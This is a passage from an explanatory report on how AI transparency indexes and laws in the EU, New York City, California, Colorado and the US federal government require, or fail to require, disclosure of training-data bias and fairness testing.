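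Some evidence suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Raman and colleagues mention a few cases in which audits led companies to modify a model, or led to predictive policing systems being suspended or modified. Microsoft's improvement after *Gender Shades* is one of the clearest examples. But in that case outsiders published error rates for named products, which customers and journalists could easily compare, so it is weak evidence that a datasheet written by the developer would have had the same effect. Raman and colleagues also caution that transparency guarantees nothing without some means of redress, and can do harm if it exposes sensitive information.

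The Transparency Index tests a more modest claim, that public scoring makes companies disclose more. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, fewer than a third of the companies contacted submitted a report, and Meta's score had halved. The indicators had changed, but that cannot explain why companies declined to take part. One said its staff were too busy to prepare a report. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scores went to such companies.

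## What must developers disclose by law, and who gets to see it?

A company can decline to take part in a voluntary index, but ignoring a legal duty to disclose can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Most of these duties are new, and governments have postponed, narrowed or proposed to repeal several of them. The laws also differ in who gets to see the information, and those that require the most detail about training data tend to restrict access to the fewest people.

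| Law | Required information | Who sees it | From when | Would it show a biased dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Origin and labelling of data, accuracy by group | Authorities, some outside assessors | December 2027 or August 2028 | Often |
| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training sources | The public | August 2025 (August 2027 for older models) | Rarely |
| New York City, hiring tools | Selection rates and impact ratios | The public | July 2023 | No, but it can show unequal results |
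| California, generative AI | General description of datasets | The public | January 2026 | Rarely |
| Colorado, automated decisions | Categories of training data, known limitations | Deployers | January 2027 | Rarely |
| US, certified health-record software | Representativeness of data, fairness tests | Clinical users | January 2025 (repeal proposed) | Sometimes |

### The EU's technical file for high-risk systems

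The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if they are for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing, or if they are part of products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices. Article 10 sets rules for the data that providers use to train and test these systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording.

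The article covers the main kinds of dataset bias. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for, which addresses representation bias. Providers must state what they assume the data measure, which can expose label bias. The maker of the health-cost algorithm, for example, would have had to state that it used future cost as a measure of need. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, so they cannot ignore historical bias just because the records are accurate.

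Article 10 sets no minimum share for any group and no maximum gap in error rates. The provider must investigate these matters and describe the work in a technical file. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including where the data came from, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and whether it might discriminate.

If such a file had broken down the training data for Rotterdam's welfare model by age, an inspector could have quickly noticed the shortage of young people. But journalists could not have used the file, because the Act makes it available to authorities and outside assessors but not to the public.

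The instructions for use that deployers receive must state the system's overall accuracy. They must also give its performance for specific groups and information about the training data, but only "when appropriate", which the Act does not define. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider must also enter these instructions in a public EU database, but systems for policing, migration and border control are exempt. A rejected job applicant could therefore look up a hiring tool's error rates by group if the provider had judged it appropriate to include them.

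Outside scrutiny of the file is limited too. Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that providers of most systems for employment, credit, education and welfare assess their own compliance. Where the law requires an outside assessor, as for many medical devices, the assessor can get full access to the training data when it needs them and run its own tests. If the data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying for a new assessment.

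Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the supervising authority for a provider's documents, and the authority must obtain them if it does not already have them. A body like the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on Facebook's job adverts, could use this power to investigate a hiring tool without relying only on outside tests. These bodies will have few such files to request until the high-risk duties take effect.

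### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the sensitive uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model of system, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives providers a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

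The amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. Auditors need to know which groups people belong to, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the restricted list. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. A bank could now use such data to check a credit model it had bought.

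An organisation that uses sensitive data to correct bias must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that this use remain "strictly necessary", and the final text includes those words.

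These safeguards protect people's privacy but may hinder good auditing. The ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to use an independent auditor. Deleting the data after a correction makes it harder to check whether the correction lasts, and in Amsterdam's welfare pilot the bias reversed direction after the developers corrected the model. Although the permission is now wider, Article 4a does not require deployers and providers of systems that are not high-risk to look for bias.

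### A draft standard for measuring bias

Article 10 does not specify how to test for bias. The European standards bodies are developing a harmonised standard for this, prEN 18283, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. If the EU adopts it, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it has met the requirements it covers. A companion draft, prEN 18284, will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

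DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft of prEN 18283 dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft's scope includes bias from the data and from other causes, such as the design of the algorithm. This is sensible because a standard confined to data would miss much of the harm described so far. The scope also refers to bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system, which gives companies considerable influence over what counts as a fault.

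Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, the provider would identify the groups at risk, starting from the protected characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk and, before running any tests, set the largest error it will tolerate. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical file.

Fixing the tolerance before the test prevents a provider from adjusting the standard to fit the result. Suppose a provider decides that the share of suitable candidates its hiring tool misses may differ between men and women by at most five percentage points. If the test then finds a gap of eight points, the tool fails. A provider that chose its tolerance after the test could pick ten points, or switch to a measure on which the tool looked better.

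The draft also requires evidence that a system is acceptable rather than presuming it. This could make a large difference in statistical testing. Suppose the same tool misses 20% of suitable men and 23% of suitable women in a test with 500 suitable people of each sex. The gap is three points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +8. The tool would pass under a rule that presumed it acceptable, because the test has not shown that the gap exceeds five points, but not under a rule that requires proof, because the true gap could be as large as eight. The provider would need to test about 3,300 suitable people of each sex to bring the top of the interval below five points.

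The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing the system's effects in the real world. A provider could therefore meet the standard without finding out that recruiters follow the tool's advice about men but ignore it about women.

Napolitano objects mainly that only the provider and the authorities will see the bias profile. An applicant will have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness the provider chose, what biases it found or how much error it decided to tolerate. Another analysis, *Standardised bias?*, questions whether standards bodies are suited to this work, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Some of the choices are political. A committee of engineers can explain that equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict, but it has no special authority to decide which a welfare office should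 prefer.

### The public summary for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, including fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must complete. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

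On the form, providers report the types of data, the languages covered, the names of large public datasets, and the websites that supplied the most text. They also state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. Most providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content came from each.

Much of this information is too general to reveal a bias. A provider reports the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. C4, with 156 billion tokens, would fall in the same range as a collection 60 times its size. The form does not require the exact mix of sources. A reader might find a Nigerian newspaper in the list of domains but would not learn how much of its text the model was trained on.

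Only two parts of the form concern the people represented in the data. In the first, the provider is asked to mention national, regional or demographic features of the overall data if that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. In the second, the description of scraped websites should include their "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics". A provider that never counted texts in African American English could truthfully leave the first field blank and describe the websites in a sentence or two.

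The form also leaves a gap on filtering. Its section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content but expressly excludes choices made to improve the model's abilities. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part, but need not report what it left out. A summary could therefore be complete without revealing that a filter had removed a disproportionate share of African American English.

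These gaps partly reflect the form's purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as its example of people the summary should help, and a publisher can use a list of websites to look for its own articles. The explanatory notice also includes a purpose more closely related to bias, helping companies that build on a model judge how diverse its training data are, but the form is much less suited to this.

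Authorities and business customers are entitled to more information than the public. Providers must prepare technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, on how they selected and filtered the data and any methods they used to detect bias. According to an online copy of the law, *Article 53 obligations for providers of general purpose AI models*, they must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from both duties, but they must still publish the public summary.

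### What the first summaries contain

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four published summaries in a January 2026 search. They came from Hugging Face, a Swiss public consortium, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The search found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though several of these companies had released updated models since the duty to publish began. Fines were not possible until August, so more summaries may have appeared since then.

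The researchers scored each summary on up to 242 points, such as whether it names the provider and whether its answers are clear. The Swiss consortium's summary of its Apertus models scored highest for transparency, at 93%. A similar document that Microsoft had published for its Phi-4 model, but had not labelled as the required summary, scored 33%. In one of its answers about data sources, Microsoft said only that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

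A provider can earn a high score by completing the form well without telling readers whom the data represent. Bria's summary scored 87%, partly because the company said it used only licensed data, about which the form asks very little. Most of the surgeons in a collection of licensed photographs could still be men. SpeakLeash came closer to answering questions about representation by using an optional field to explain that it had also trained its Polish model on Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages.

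### New York City's hiring audits

In the United States, the oldest of these laws covers a tool's results rather than its training data. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must tell candidates that they use such a tool.

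An audit of this kind can show that a tool recommends fewer Black women than white men, but not why. It does not have to describe the training data or measure whether the tool's recommendations were correct. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may combine results from several employers, so opposite disparities can cancel out. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

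Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer ignored the law or had no tool to audit.

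The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints is a weak method because candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

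### California and Colorado

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a general description of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of items, the types of labels, any cleaning, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted work. They do not have to disclose which groups of people appear in the data or wrote them. The law sets no penalty of its own.

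OpenAI and Anthropic responded by describing their sources in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users, without listing individual datasets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms.

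Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers would also have had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had used and how they had tested for bias. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. Developers must still describe the categories of training data to deployers, but a bank could not learn from a category such as "past loan applications" whether the applicants were treated fairly.

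### US federal rules

Federal disclosure rules go furthest in health care. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to let clinical users see 31 details about the predictive tools they supply. These include how well the training data represent different groups of patients and the results of any fairness tests. Of the US rules, this one comes closest to revealing a biased dataset to someone who could act on it. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing the rule to reduce the burden on developers.

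The FDA regulates medical devices by reviewing evidence that manufacturers submit, and it publishes a summary of each decision. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that manufacturers of AI devices test performance separately for different groups and publicly describe the patients in the tests, but guidance is not binding. In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy on software that advises doctors, so that more of it can reach hospitals without FDA review. Manufacturers of software that is exempt from review do not have to produce these summaries, which reviewers have found to be incomplete.

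The usefulness of disclosure also depends on whether someone acts on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group and intent need not be proved. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 went further. These steps guide federal agencies but do not bind the courts, and people can still sue, as Derek Mobley has sued Workday. Without a federal investigator, though, an applicant who finds a low impact ratio has to pay for the expert analysis that could connect it to an unlawful practice.

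In a second executive order, in December 2025, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law by name. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it can discourage states from passing new ones, since defending them may be expensive.

### The case for lighter duties

The European Union gives cost as a main reason for its postponement. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to guess what the law required and might have paid for work they later had to redo. The burden falls hardest on small firms. The original Act already let them use a simplified technical file, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger companies. Raman and colleagues favour duties to disclose and test, but they also want these duties designed to avoid overloading smaller companies.

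Cost does less to explain who publishes the public summaries. The four that Blankvoort and colleagues found came from relatively small organisations, while companies with far larger legal departments had published none. The comparison is not entirely fair, because developers who already publish their datasets can fill in the form easily. But it suggests that the largest companies' reluctance has more to do with copyright claims and secrecy than with the cost of the form.

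The Commission dealt with secrecy by asking for less detail wherever a source is commercially sensitive. New York's approach avoids much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, because an employer can publish selection rates by group without revealing anything about a model's design or training data. The EU could likewise publish the measures, tolerances and test results in a bias profile and keep the rest of the technical file confidential. Results for very small groups might still have to stay private.

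Companies also complain that terms such as "sufficiently representative" are too vague to follow. A fixed number would be clearer, but no single number would suit both a cancer test and a hiring tool. For this reason, Raman and colleagues argue that the law should specify what developers of general-purpose AI must investigate and disclose, not what counts as a fair outcome. The draft standard similarly has each provider commit to its own limit.

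Under that approach, a company can still investigate the wrong thing thoroughly. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective may give official approval to an unfair policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives those people considered and why they thought the label was a good stand-in. The EU's technical file already has to state what a system is designed to optimise and why, so an authority could ask these questions without a new law. The people the system judges could not ask them, because they will not see the file.
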